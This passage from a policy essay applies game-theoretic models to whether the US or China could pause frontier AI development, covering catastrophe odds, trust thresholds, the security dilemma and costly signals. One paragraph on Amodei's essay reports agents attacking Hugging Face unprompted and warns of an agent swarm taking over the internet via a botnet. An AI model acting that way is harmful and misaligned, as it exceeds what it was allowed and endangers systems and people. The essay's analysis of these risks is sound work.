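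Without this assumption, the follower continues to the end of the scale, and its safety research progresses half as fast as the leader's. The chance of catastrophe is then 99 percent in a race and 94 percent if the leader pauses alone. Even with a 24-month mutual pause, it is 79 percent. Restraint by one side therefore achieves little unless the other side also becomes safer. If the follower's safety research matched the leader's, the chance of catastrophe after a lone pause would be 62 percent. If the follower instead adopted half of the leader's safety progress on top of its own normal research, it would be 47 percent. A country that slowed down alone would therefore have good reason to share its safety findings, even with its rival.

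The best time to pause alone also depends on how fast AI progresses. When Gan doubles the full-speed journey from 18 to 36 months, the best lone pause starts around month 15 and leaves a 49 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 87 percent in a race. A leader that can pause for only a year does best to wait until later in a long journey, when there is more danger to reduce.

### Safety rules that backfire

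A government might prefer to regulate its AI companies instead of pausing them. In the model, a rule that makes domestic AI safer can make the world more dangerous if a foreign rival keeps racing.

One of the rules that Gan tests has a developer slow down just enough to keep monthly risk below a limit. Another makes developers do their research with models from some months earlier, which restrains the process of AI improving AI. Without a rival, these rules would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 65 and 68 percent respectively. With a rival racing, they would raise it from 80 percent to 97 and 87 percent.

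Both rules slow the leader mainly late in development, when its systems are already very capable. The follower then has time to catch up, so the world has two sets of extremely powerful systems instead of one, and the second is built with less safety knowledge. The follower's contribution to the risk rises from 13 percentage points in a race to 47 under the ceiling and 36 under the rule on older models.

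| What the leader does while the follower races | Chance of catastrophe if the first arrival ends the danger | Chance if both countries run to the end | Shortest catch-up time along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% | 9.9 months |
| Pauses for 12 months and works on safety | 29% | 94% | 0 |
| Pauses for 12 months and serves customers | 71% | 96% | 0 |
| Spends 5% of computing power on capability and 25% on safety throughout | 41% | 86% | 4.5 months |
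| Races, but moves computing power from customers until safety has 25% | 57% | 99% | 9.9 months |
| Obeys a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% | 1.5 months |
| Does research with older models | 87% | 97% | 3.9 months |

The two pauses in the table are equally long, but the chance of catastrophe is 29 percent if the leader uses the time for safety research and 71 percent if it doesn't. The table also includes a policy of moving computing power from customers to safety research. This would reduce the companies' sales but not the country's lead, so the strategic argument against acting alone doesn't apply. The policy's benefit disappears, however, if the first arrival doesn't end the danger.

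With no foreign rival, coordinated domestic developers would put 0.06 percent of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent. With a rival, the same policy would let the rival overtake them after about 13.6 months. If safety spending stays at its normal level, the best constant share for capability research that keeps the lead is 2.5 percent, which leaves a 57 percent chance of catastrophe. On these assumptions, a cautious country's best policy carries about nine times the chance of catastrophe when it has a racing rival.

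A leader can gain time by slowing the follower. If the catch-up time is twice the usual measure of the lead, as it is here, cutting the follower's own research by 10 percent and cutting diffusion by 10 percent each add about 0.6 months. The effects differ for larger changes. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, while halving diffusion lengthens it to 14.9. With diffusion halved, the leader could pause for about 15 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 29 to 18 percent. Better security against theft and copying would mainly reduce diffusion, while restrictions on chips would mainly slow the follower's own research.

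### When the leader stops and the follower races

Gan assumes that the follower races. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the follower prefers to race even though the leader has stopped. They call this scenario Subversion.

Suppose the leader's capability gap, Δ, is 0.2, technological uncertainty, σ, is 0.1, and the winner takes everything. Suppose also that K is 2, so both states consider losing control twice as bad as winning is good. If the two make the same choice, the leader has an 88 percent chance of reaching superintelligence first. Their formulas then give these payoffs:

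| | C | T | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Follower | 0.12 | 0.21 | −0.20 | −0.26 |

The leader does better by pausing, whatever the follower does. Racing would raise its chance of winning, but it is likely to win anyway, so the gain isn't worth the extra risk of losing control. The follower does better by racing, whether or not the leader pauses. If it races while the leader pauses, its chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 percent. Only the follower has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

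The leader pauses alone out of self-interest. It would pause at any K above about 1.35, whereas the follower would match a pause only above about 3.56. The chance of catastrophe is 5.7 percent, well below the 15 percent of a mutual race, because the more likely winner is now careful. The leader would still prefer a mutual pause, which would raise its payoff by 0.37, from 0.51 to 0.88, and lower the follower's by only 0.09.

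The leader could therefore offer a bargain, promising the follower a share of the benefits of a safe superintelligence, which the model represents as a lower winner's advantage, W. If W fell from 1 to below about 0.66, the follower would prefer to join the pause. The follower would find such a promise hard to believe, since the leader would have to honour it after becoming far stronger.

### How big is the American lead?

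Both models depend on the gap between the two countries, which people measure in several ways. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese AI about six to seven months behind American AI, and estimates that it would be about 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American developers closely. The second number is much more uncertain because it describes a hypothetical situation rather than existing AI systems.

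The American lead is larger when measured by computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts American AI computing power at about nine times China's. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, cites a White House figure of 74 percent for the American share of the world's total. Both figures can be right if China has around 8 percent. According to an analysis in a paper by the AI company Anthropic, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, Huawei will have 4 percent of Nvidia's aggregate computing capacity in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. That analysis compares two chipmakers, so it does not count the computing power that Chinese companies get from American chips they smuggle in or use through data centres abroad.

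China is much closer on other measures. According to Kumari, Chinese models can handle about 75 percent of the engineering tasks that one measurement company tracks, at around a fifth of the cost of American models, and they accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face last year. These figures measure usefulness and popularity, and a country could lead on both while still being behind on the most difficult tasks, where American models keep their advantage. The time lag and computing power matter most for a pause at the frontier.

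The six-to-seven-month lag fits Gan's scenario well, but the computing figures fit less well. If China has a ninth of America's computing power, the square-root rule implies that its own research runs at about a third of the American speed, rather than the 13 percent in the scenario. In variants of the model, a follower at 27 percent of the leader's speed catches up in 9.1 months, and one at 42 percent catches up in 7.6 months. A lone American pause might then have to end after eight or nine months instead of twelve. This estimate is rough because it assumes that both countries use their computing power equally well and for the same purposes.

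Parrack gives a reason to expect the opposite. As AI takes over more research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, so its advantage in chips increasingly becomes an advantage in research speed. If research speed were proportional to computing power, China's would be 11 percent of America's, close to the figure in the scenario. But national totals can mislead. One objection Parrack considers is that China might pool its computing power in one project while the American supply stays divided among competing companies.

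### The dispute over pacing

The question entered active political debate on 12 September 2026, when the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei called for developers to improve their models more slowly because AI was contributing more and more to building its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

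His plan starts with independent evaluators inside each company, then adds common limits for companies in democratic countries, and ends with an attempt to coordinate with China. By "pacing" he does not mean halting. He argued that "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend.

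Amodei also accepted that the US lead limits how far American companies can slow down. In Kumari's summary of his argument, if they slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects could move ahead and create a serious national security risk. Amodei therefore wanted to widen the lead at the same time, through chip restrictions and better protection against theft. In November, he went further on domestic policy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposing legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He still called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

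Under the assumptions of Gan's model, a one-year delay looks feasible for the United States alone, but a second year looks unwise unless China slows down too. In the model, a leader that puts 5 percent of its computing power into capability research takes 33 months to finish instead of 18 and never loses the lead. To gain two full years, it would have to cut that share to about 1.6 percent. It would still finish first, but at the narrowest point the follower would need less than three months to catch up. If the leader put 25 percent into safety in both cases, the longer delay would also be more dangerous, because the follower's systems would have more time to do harm.

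President Trump rejected the idea two days after the essay appeared. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, he said "Whoever wins AI wins" and wanted America to keep its lead. Leavy (2026) sided with him in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. If the winner does take everything, W in the model of Roussel and colleagues is at its maximum, which makes racing as attractive as possible. Even then, a leader with a large enough gap does better to pause at moderate values of K. Trump's statement is about the value of winning and doesn't address how much a short pause would reduce the chance of winning.

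ChinaTalk argues that slowing down alone would shrink the American lead less than most people expect, so the United States could regulate AI without an agreement. Chinese developers save effort by staying close behind American ones, because they can adopt methods that have already been shown to work. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have fewer proven methods to adopt and would slow down too. Each step up in capability also takes several times as much computing power, so American companies could give up a large share of theirs and be set back less than the size of that share suggests.

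The analysis considers two ways for the United States to slow down. Limiting computing power, or the use of AI to automate AI research, would give up a substantial part of its lead but probably not all of it. If companies kept building models and only delayed their release, the real gap would probably hold and might even grow, because Chinese developers would have less to learn from. Delaying release would leave time to test a model before the public gets it, but it is hardly restraint, because the most capable systems would continue to advance inside the companies. The attack on Hugging Face began during an internal evaluation, so a delayed release would not have prevented it.

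Most of what safety advocates ask for would set the United States back even less. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would set the country back perhaps 1 or 2 percent in the race, compared with its tenfold advantage in computing power. The post leaves out a full pause, on the grounds that most people who discuss one want it to be mutual. The estimate is persuasive for testing and reporting rules, but it does not apply to the year or two that Amodei has in mind.

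In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, so they recommend preparing for it. One of their recommendations is to extend the American lead over China, to allow more time to manage risks and to gain leverage in negotiations.

Measures that make it safer for the United States to slow down alone may also make a mutual slowdown less likely, because they may convince Beijing that the slowdown is a pretext for holding China back. The Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for doing so, according to The Straits Times. This risk matters little to an American government that expects no cooperation, but one that hopes to turn a short pause of its own into a long mutual pause could lose the mutual pause, which is the more valuable part of the plan.

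*Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, reads the essay as a plan for the Subversion world and objects that this world ends when the follower fears catastrophe more, "not when its chip supply falls". The column is right about the follower's choice. In the example above, doubling the capability gap to 0.4 would not persuade the follower to pause. But it would cut the follower's chance of beating a paused leader from 38 to 8 percent, and the chance of catastrophe from 5.7 to 1.1 percent.

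### Stopping out of self-interest

The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that each state should stop its own companies from building AI that nobody can control, because such a system would be a disaster for the state that built it. This reason for acting alone doesn't depend on the size of the lead. According to Roussel and colleagues, the institute called in October 2025 for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and controllably.

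The argument for restraint is strong if a government is sure that the system would escape. An escaped system gives its builder no strategic control, so building it first brings no advantage. The rival might still build one, which would be terrible, but building a second would not help. Restraint is then the better choice whatever the rival does, as in Safe Harmony. This restraint is also narrower than a general pause, because the state can keep developing systems that it knows how to control.

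Much depends on that certainty, and developers cannot yet reliably tell which future systems they could control. A government that sees an 85 percent chance of success faces a gamble with a large prize. At those odds, in the example with a gap of 0.2, the leader would pause while its rival raced if K exceeded 1.35. The threshold was 8.9 for two equal states and is about 16 for the follower in this example. Self-interest is therefore a much stronger argument for pausing alone in Washington, which is ahead, than in Beijing. It would become a good argument in both capitals if evidence showed that control was likely to fail.

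### Restraint by the weaker side

If China paused while the United States raced, the direct effect on the risk of catastrophe would be small. In Gan's scenario, the leader's systems alone carry a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, so removing the follower completely would lower the total only from 80 percent to 75 percent. In the example from Roussel and colleagues, a pause by the follower alone lowers the risk from 15 percent to 14.6 percent. For this slight reduction, the follower would give up most of its small chance of winning the race.

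The trailing country's restraint matters far more once the leader has stopped. In the same example, it removes the remaining 5.7 percent, and in Gan's scenario it allows a pause to last two or three years instead of one.

A follower could also persuade the leader to pause by pausing first. If K in the example is 1 instead of 2, the leader races when the follower races, because it fears being overtaken, but would pause if the follower did. The follower's payoff is about −0.05 if both race, and 0.12 if it pauses first and the leader sees this and pauses too. But the leader knows that the follower could then get 0.26 by secretly starting again.

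## How much each side must trust the other

A leading state that is willing to pause if the follower does must judge whether the follower will. In an assurance game, two states that both prefer mutual restraint can still race because they mistrust each other, and each side's racing then seems to confirm the other's mistrust.

How confident does a state have to be? Suppose it puts the probability that its rival will restrain itself at p. Holding back then brings an expected payoff of pC + (1 − p)S, and advancing brings pT + (1 − p)R. In an assurance game, holding back is at least as good when

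- p ≥ (R − S) / ((C − T) + (R − S))

The right-hand side is the *trust threshold*. A state loses R − S by holding back when its rival races, and C − T by advancing when its rival holds back. The larger the first loss is relative to the second, the more trust the state needs.

If a lone racer's risk of catastrophe is raised to 40 percent, Gan's example is an assurance game with C = 2.5, T = 2.2, R = 1.0 and S = 0.4. The threshold is then 0.6 / (0.3 + 0.6), or two thirds, so Washington should pause only if it thinks the chance that Beijing will pause is at least two in three. We calculated this threshold using Gan's formulas, and it is not an estimate of how much trust the real governments need.

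Suppose early warning of a Chinese breakout would let the United States resume in time to recover some of the lost ground, which raises S to 0.7. The threshold falls to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.3), or one half, because misplaced trust would do less harm. This holds even though China is no more trustworthy than before.

The formula gives very different answers for the other assurance games in the literature.

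| Assurance game | C | T | R | S | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan, lone racer's risk at 40% | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 67% |
| Abraham and colleagues, invented numbers with a harm of 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 67% |
| Roussel and colleagues, equal states, K = 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 | 48% |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, last stage | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |

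The two lowest figures deserve little weight because they come from numbers chosen to show which outcome a state prefers, while the threshold depends on how strongly the state prefers it. The model by Roussel and colleagues is more useful here because we can vary K, the harm from losing control. A government that is more afraid of losing control needs less trust in its rival. For two equal states, the threshold falls from 79 percent when K is 2 to 48 percent when K is 3 and 20 percent when K is 5.

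### The security dilemma

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked what makes cooperation between wary states more likely. He started with the stag hunt. A hunter who would rather share a stag than catch a rabbit alone may still abandon the hunt because he fears that another hunter might not understand the situation, might be unable to resist a passing rabbit, or might distrust someone else in the group. If he says so, he makes things worse, because he gives the others a reason to doubt him.

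Jervis argued that cooperation becomes more likely if C or S rises, T or R falls, or each side becomes more confident in the other. In Gan's example, changing any one of these payoffs by 0.3 in the right direction lowers the threshold from two thirds to one half.

Jervis thought the fear of being exploited, and so ending up with S, did the most damage. A hunter who will starve if he doesn't eat today goes after the rabbit however much he trusts his friends. A state that could survive being cheated can wait and see what its rival does. In the American debate about the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe. The argument over whether America's lead in AI is large enough to allow a pause is similar.

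A state that is much stronger than its neighbours is safe from them, but it can also exploit them, so they will trust it less. Widening the American lead would make it safer for Washington to trust Beijing, but would probably make it riskier for Beijing to trust Washington.

This is an example of the *security dilemma*, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. Jervis argued that its severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether observers can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence.

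| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers can't tell offence from defence** | Doubly dangerous | A dilemma, but both sides may still feel secure |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

Military uses of AI are hard to tell apart from civilian ones. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that the two are deeply intertwined and often work in exactly the same way. Nuclear weapons programmes, by contrast, need distinctive facilities. A pause raises a similar difficulty, since chips that run safety experiments this month could train a more capable model next month.

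Whether AI favours offence is more disputed. James Fearon, another contributor, doubts that it would allow a disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, because nobody could test such an attack realistically and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons around or keep its systems off the network. Jervis treated nuclear deterrence as equivalent to an advantage for the defence, because an attacker would itself be destroyed. If Fearon is right, the two countries are in the top right cell, which Jervis thought came closest to most periods of history. They would be in the top left cell if a superintelligence could overcome an enemy's nuclear deterrent, as Katzke and Futerman assume.

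What leaders believe may matter more than who is right. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, warns that a state could attack a rival's AI programme because it feared a disarming strike, even if such a strike was technically impossible. Jervis gives the example of 1914, when trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage but Europe's leaders expected a quick war that whoever moved first would win. He argued that if they had understood their own weapons, they would have been in the doubly stable world.

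### Fear or ambition

A security dilemma explains how states that only want to be safe can become enemies, but some enemies may have become so for other reasons. In *Introduction*, a tribute to Jervis, Gavin recalls being stunned to realise that Jervis did not think the security dilemma had caused the Cold War.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled this question in a 2005 book on trust between states. In his models, a state does not know whether its rival is *security-seeking* or *exploitative*. In our notation, a security-seeking state has C above T, so it would return cooperation, while an exploitative state has T above C and would take advantage of a cooperating rival. Kydd defines trust as the belief that the rival is security-seeking, and a security-seeking state cooperates only if that belief is strong enough.

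Trust in this sense is not quite the p of our formula, because a security-seeking rival may race too, if it does not trust *you*. Suppose Washington is 80 percent sure that Beijing is security-seeking, and thinks a security-seeking Beijing would have an 80 percent chance of trusting Washington enough to hold back. The chance that Beijing holds back is then only 64 percent, just short of the two thirds that Gan's example requires. (An exploitative Beijing would certainly advance.)

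Mistrust can also feed on itself without anyone reasoning badly. Suppose again that Washington is 80 percent sure of Beijing's good intentions and then sees China expand its AI programme. An exploitative China would certainly have done so, and a security-seeking one might have done so out of fear, say with a probability of one in four. By the ordinary rules of probability, Washington's confidence should fall to

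- (0.8 × 0.25) / (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1) = 50 percent

Washington's trust in Beijing is below the threshold, so Washington races. That is the right choice if Beijing was exploitative, but if Beijing was only frightened, the result is a tragedy because both states wanted mutual restraint.

Kydd concluded that mistrust is much more often justified than not. He saw the early Cold War as an example, in which a security-minded and initially trusting United States faced a suspicious and possibly expansionist Soviet Union. This historical fit is weak evidence for the theory, because a model like this can account for almost any behaviour given the right assumptions about beliefs. The theory is more useful for showing which acts can reassure a rival. An act that a state would take whether or not it was exploitative doesn't show which kind of state it is, so reassurance has to come from acts that an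 exploitative state would avoid, which the next section discusses.

### Knowing that the other knows

A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Two governments could both understand the danger of AI and still race because their understanding is not common knowledge.

Suppose secret experiments convince each government that the risk from one side racing alone is 40 percent, rather than the 20 percent that made Gan's original example a prisoner's dilemma. Washington thinks there is only a 60 percent chance that Beijing has seen similar results. If Beijing still believed the risk was 20 percent, it would race whatever Washington did, so Washington can't put the chance of Chinese restraint above 60 percent. Washington would need that chance to be at least 67 percent to hold back, so it races.

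If a spy then reports that Beijing does have the results, Washington still has to ask whether Beijing knows that Washington has them too. If Beijing thinks there is only a 60 percent chance that Washington has them, Beijing will race, and Washington, expecting this, will also race. Announcing the results together would remove these doubts, even though neither government would learn anything new about AI.

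Abraham and colleagues suggest that incentives will favour acceleration until the two countries base coordination on common knowledge of the global risks. Even a modest dialogue could help build that knowledge. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic aim for the talks Washington and Beijing have agreed to hold is to discuss how each country sees the risks.

Common knowledge of a danger does not always encourage restraint. Jervis observed that the 1950s would have been more dangerous if leaders had fully understood their situation. Both superpowers relied on vulnerable weapons, which gave an advantage to whoever struck first, and a better-informed government would have felt more pressure to strike. A joint finding that AI is hard to control would favour restraint, but a joint finding that the first superintelligence would bring lasting military dominance might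 discourage it.

Even if the two sides agree about the risk, each may still be unsure whether the other has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies this problem among competing AI firms. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals do. If the firms cannot monitor one another properly, the result is a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that the others will quit first. States that could not monitor each other's laboratories might face the same problem.

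### Compliance and capability

Reliable evidence that a rival is keeping its promise raises p, the probability a side assigns to the other's cooperation, and so makes restraint more attractive in an assurance game. Information about how advanced the rival's AI is, however, can make a race either safer or more dangerous.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) were surprised by how often knowing the teams' capabilities does harm. In their model, each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 after a disaster. Here e stands for enmity, and when e is 1, a rival's success is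 as bad for a team as a disaster.

A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

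A team that does not know even its own capability can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race, so in these three examples it takes no risks, though it would take some at lower values of μ. A team that knows its own capability but not its rival's cuts corners if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only when both teams are weak. When both teams know both capabilities, the leader cuts corners if the other team is close behind, even if both are highly capable. As capability becomes more important, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close in capability, so it becomes more dangerous for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

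In this model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They keep the other basic assumptions for two states but give each state a chance of winning equal to

- e^(mk) / (e^(mk) + e^(mk′))

where k is the state's score, k′ is its rival's and e is here the mathematical constant. The parameter m measures how decisive a lead is. If m is zero, the race is a coin toss, and as m grows, even a tiny lead becomes certain victory.

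When luck affects who wins, publicly known capabilities are riskier than private ones only if the race is highly decisive. With μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, they become riskier at about m = 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning. Below that, public capabilities are safer, because cutting corners improves the chance of winning too little to justify the danger, and states that can see each other's capabilities respond to this more strongly than states that can't. States that don't know their own capability are still at least as safe as states that do, but neither the United States nor China could return to that ignorance.

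The uncertainty σ in the model by Roussel and colleagues plays the same role as 1/m. Their σ of 0.1, which most of our earlier examples used, corresponds to an m of 10, where open information is the more dangerous kind. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers m to 5, where open information is the safer kind. The comparison is rough because the two models describe safety differently, but it suggests that whether AI is on the safe side of this line depends on the size of σ, which nobody has measured.

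Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race becomes more dangerous if the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too. Each state's caution then lowers its own chance of winning, while its rival's carelessness can undo some of the benefit. If winner and loser contribute equally to the risk, and enmity is 0.9, states that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, cut their safety effort by up to 45 percent.

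The paper illustrates the theory with four historical cases:

- In the 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his stock of long-range missiles, hoping that the United States would give up. He offered no proof. Washington believed it was behind and built missiles as fast as it could, and by 1961 it had 40 against the Soviet Union's four.
- The launch of Sputnik in 1957 was public proof of Soviet ability, and the two countries were close. President Eisenhower, who had given speed a low priority, hurried the American satellite programme.
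- South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret, and no rival raced to match it.
- Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states without nuclear weapons know they are far behind and don't try to catch up.

All four cases have other possible explanations, and in the missile case the supposed gap did not exist. Still, they are a reason not to treat openness as good in itself. Sarah Kreps, in her collection with colleagues, argues that a long period of uncertainty about rivals' AI would invite miscalculation, and that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. She is mainly worried about conflict between states. Openness might reduce that danger while increasing the pressure to cut corners.

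Both models also leave out the possibility that the states agree to stop racing. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can undermine the trust an agreement needs. Ideally, a government negotiating a pause could prove that it had stopped its training runs without revealing how capable its models were. The section on verification covers whether inspectors could confirm a halt without learning about the models' capabilities.

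### How Washington and Beijing see each other

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said at a panel reported by VOA that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, both sides can see that the race is close. In a highly decisive race, that is when the models above predict the most corner-cutting. Beijing would also have a reason to reject a pause that would preserve the US lead.

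Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards *superintelligence*. McGuire's point doesn't contradict them, because China could be trying to catch up in commercial and military AI without wanting to build a system that nobody can control. From Washington, an effort to catch up and a race to superintelligence would look much the same for a long time, since both need chips, engineers and data centres.

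China has binding AI rules. Its interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, required companies whose public services could influence opinion to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. But the measures exempted systems that were not offered to the Chinese public, so they did not limit how capable a model could become inside a laboratory. They are good evidence that Beijing can control its companies, but they give little reason to think it would hold back their most advanced models.

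American leaders mostly talk about China as a competitor for the lead in AI. According to VOA, Trump has made clear he does not want to share that lead. Beijing publicly objects to being shut out. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 did not name the United States, but it opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. The Global Times made the same complaint about Amodei's essay, though the Chinese experts who contributed to the World Internet Conference's work share his worry about losing control of AI.

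The two states may both be frightened and want safety, but mistake each other's precautions for ambition. Or China might use an American pause to overtake the United States, as Trump and Leavy fear. From Beijing's perspective, the United States could equally be talking about safety while trying to make its lead permanent. Most of the public evidence fits more than one of these readings, since a frightened state and an ambitious one would both buy chips and say they wanted peace. A government might also impose export controls either to gain time for safety work or to win.

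The first reading seems at least as plausible as the others, but the evidence is far too thin for either government to be two-thirds confident in it. Public statements add little evidence because, as Jervis noted, a state that wants its rival to cooperate has good reason to understate what it would gain by cheating.

He also described two opposite ways of misjudging a rival. In 1949, the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, assured senators that the NATO treaty was aimed only at armed aggression, and compared any country that felt threatened by it to the guilty who flee when nobody is chasing them. By that logic, if the Soviets objected, they must be planning aggression. An American official who is sure that chip controls are purely defensive could make the same mistake about a Chinese complaint. Britain made the opposite mistake in the 1930s. It had concluded that the First World War resulted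 from an avoidable misunderstanding, so it treated Hitler as an insecure statesman with limited grievances.

Such views change slowly. In the 1950s, American military officers disagreed about whether the Soviet Union wanted to conquer the world or only to expand. Less than twenty years later, 36 percent of officers in a survey that Jervis cites thought Soviet motives were mainly defensive.

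## How a state can show that it means to restrain itself

If Beijing promised to pause its most advanced AI projects, Washington would learn very little, because a China that planned to cheat would make the same promise. Washington would learn much more from an action that an honest government would have an 80 percent chance of taking and a dishonest one a 20 percent chance. Seeing that action should raise Washington's confidence that Beijing is honest to 80 percent if it had been 50 percent before.

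Game theorists call statements that require no sacrifice *cheap talk*. Cheap talk works well between people who have no reason to mislead each other. A friend who tells you which coffee shop she is going to gains nothing by sending you to the wrong one. But a state benefits from its rival's restraint whatever it plans to do itself, so even a government that did not intend to stop would have good reason to call for a mutual pause.

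Statements can still help if they are precise. If a state promises not to train any model with more than a stated amount of computing power, the other side knows what would count as cheating, whereas a promise to develop AI responsibly leaves that unclear.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

A *costly signal* is an act that reveals a state's intentions because a state planning to cheat would lose too much by taking it. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two kinds. A leader can *sink costs* by spending money at the outset that he cannot recover whatever he does next, for example to mobilise troops. He can also *tie his hands* so that he suffers only if he goes back on his word, usually by making a public commitment that voters would punish him for breaking.

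Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) adds two more kinds of cost. *Instalment costs* fall due later, whether or not the state keeps its word, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. A state incurs *reducible costs* at the outset but can recover them by keeping its word. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs made a signal more credible even when they were low, while the other three kinds worked only when the costs were high.

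Much of this theory grew out of the study of threats, but promises of restraint are harder to make credible. Yoder (2026) explains why in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*. A state that means to fight loses nothing by threatening publicly, since it will never have to back down, and any weapons it buys to show its intent will be useful in the war. A state that wants to reassure a rival usually has to make itself more vulnerable, for instance by cutting its forces, which harms it even if it is honest. Honest states are therefore reluctant to make strong gestures, and dishonest states can easily copy weak ones.

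### What would deter a cheat

Consider two governments that both have the payoffs of Gan's example. If its rival trusts it and holds back, the honest one keeps its promise and gets C, while the cheat breaks out and gets T. Without that trust, both sides race and get R. By our own arithmetic, being trusted is worth

- C − R = 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 to the honest state
- T − R = 3.2 − 1.0 = 2.2 to the cheat

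Suppose a state tries to prove its good faith by spending money, such as by funding an international safety institute. The honest state would pay up to 1.5 to be trusted, but a state that intends to cheat would pay up to 2.2. Any price high enough to deter the cheat would also deter the honest state. At a price of 2, only the cheat would pay, so paying would be evidence of bad faith.

The result changes if the state gives up something it would need for a breakout, perhaps by dismantling its largest data centres or putting them under joint control. This lowers T and leaves C unchanged. If the loss is greater than T − C, which is 0.7, even a state that would otherwise cheat does better by complying. With a loss of 1.0, for example, breaking out brings 2.2 and complying brings 2.5. The rival then no longer has to work out which kind of government it is dealing with. A penalty that fell only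 on cheats would have the same effect and could make up part of the 0.7.

An act is good evidence that a state means to restrain itself if a state that planned to cheat would lose much more by it than an honest one would. Speeches, summits and even generous spending on institutes do not meet this test. A state can meet it by giving up the means of a breakout or by accepting a punishment that it could not later escape.

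In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) call the first of these a "foreclosure guarantee" because it takes an option away. They use "restraint" differently, to mean an American promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, but the same reasoning about costs applies.

The chips that make a breakout possible are also the chips a state would need if its rival broke out first, so even an honest state takes a risk by giving them up. Suppose Washington expects a race unless it makes a gesture, and values a race at 1.0 and mutual restraint at 2.5. If an unreciprocated gesture would leave Washington with 0.6, the gesture is worthwhile if the chance that Beijing reciprocates is at least about 21 percent. If it would leave Washington with 0.3, the chance has to be at least about 32 percent.

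The other difficulty is that restraint by one side removes only that side's temptation to break out. If Washington dismantled its data centres, Beijing could fully trust its assurances and still get a payoff of 3.2 from a breakout. Both sides therefore have to give something up, and neither wants to go first.

### Osgood's small steps

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that a state could show restraint by taking peaceful steps unilaterally. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports a talk in which he argued that the great powers already responded to each other's moves. Since one belligerent step prompted another, a peaceful step might prompt a peaceful one in return. He also insisted that the other side would misunderstand words until actions made them clear.

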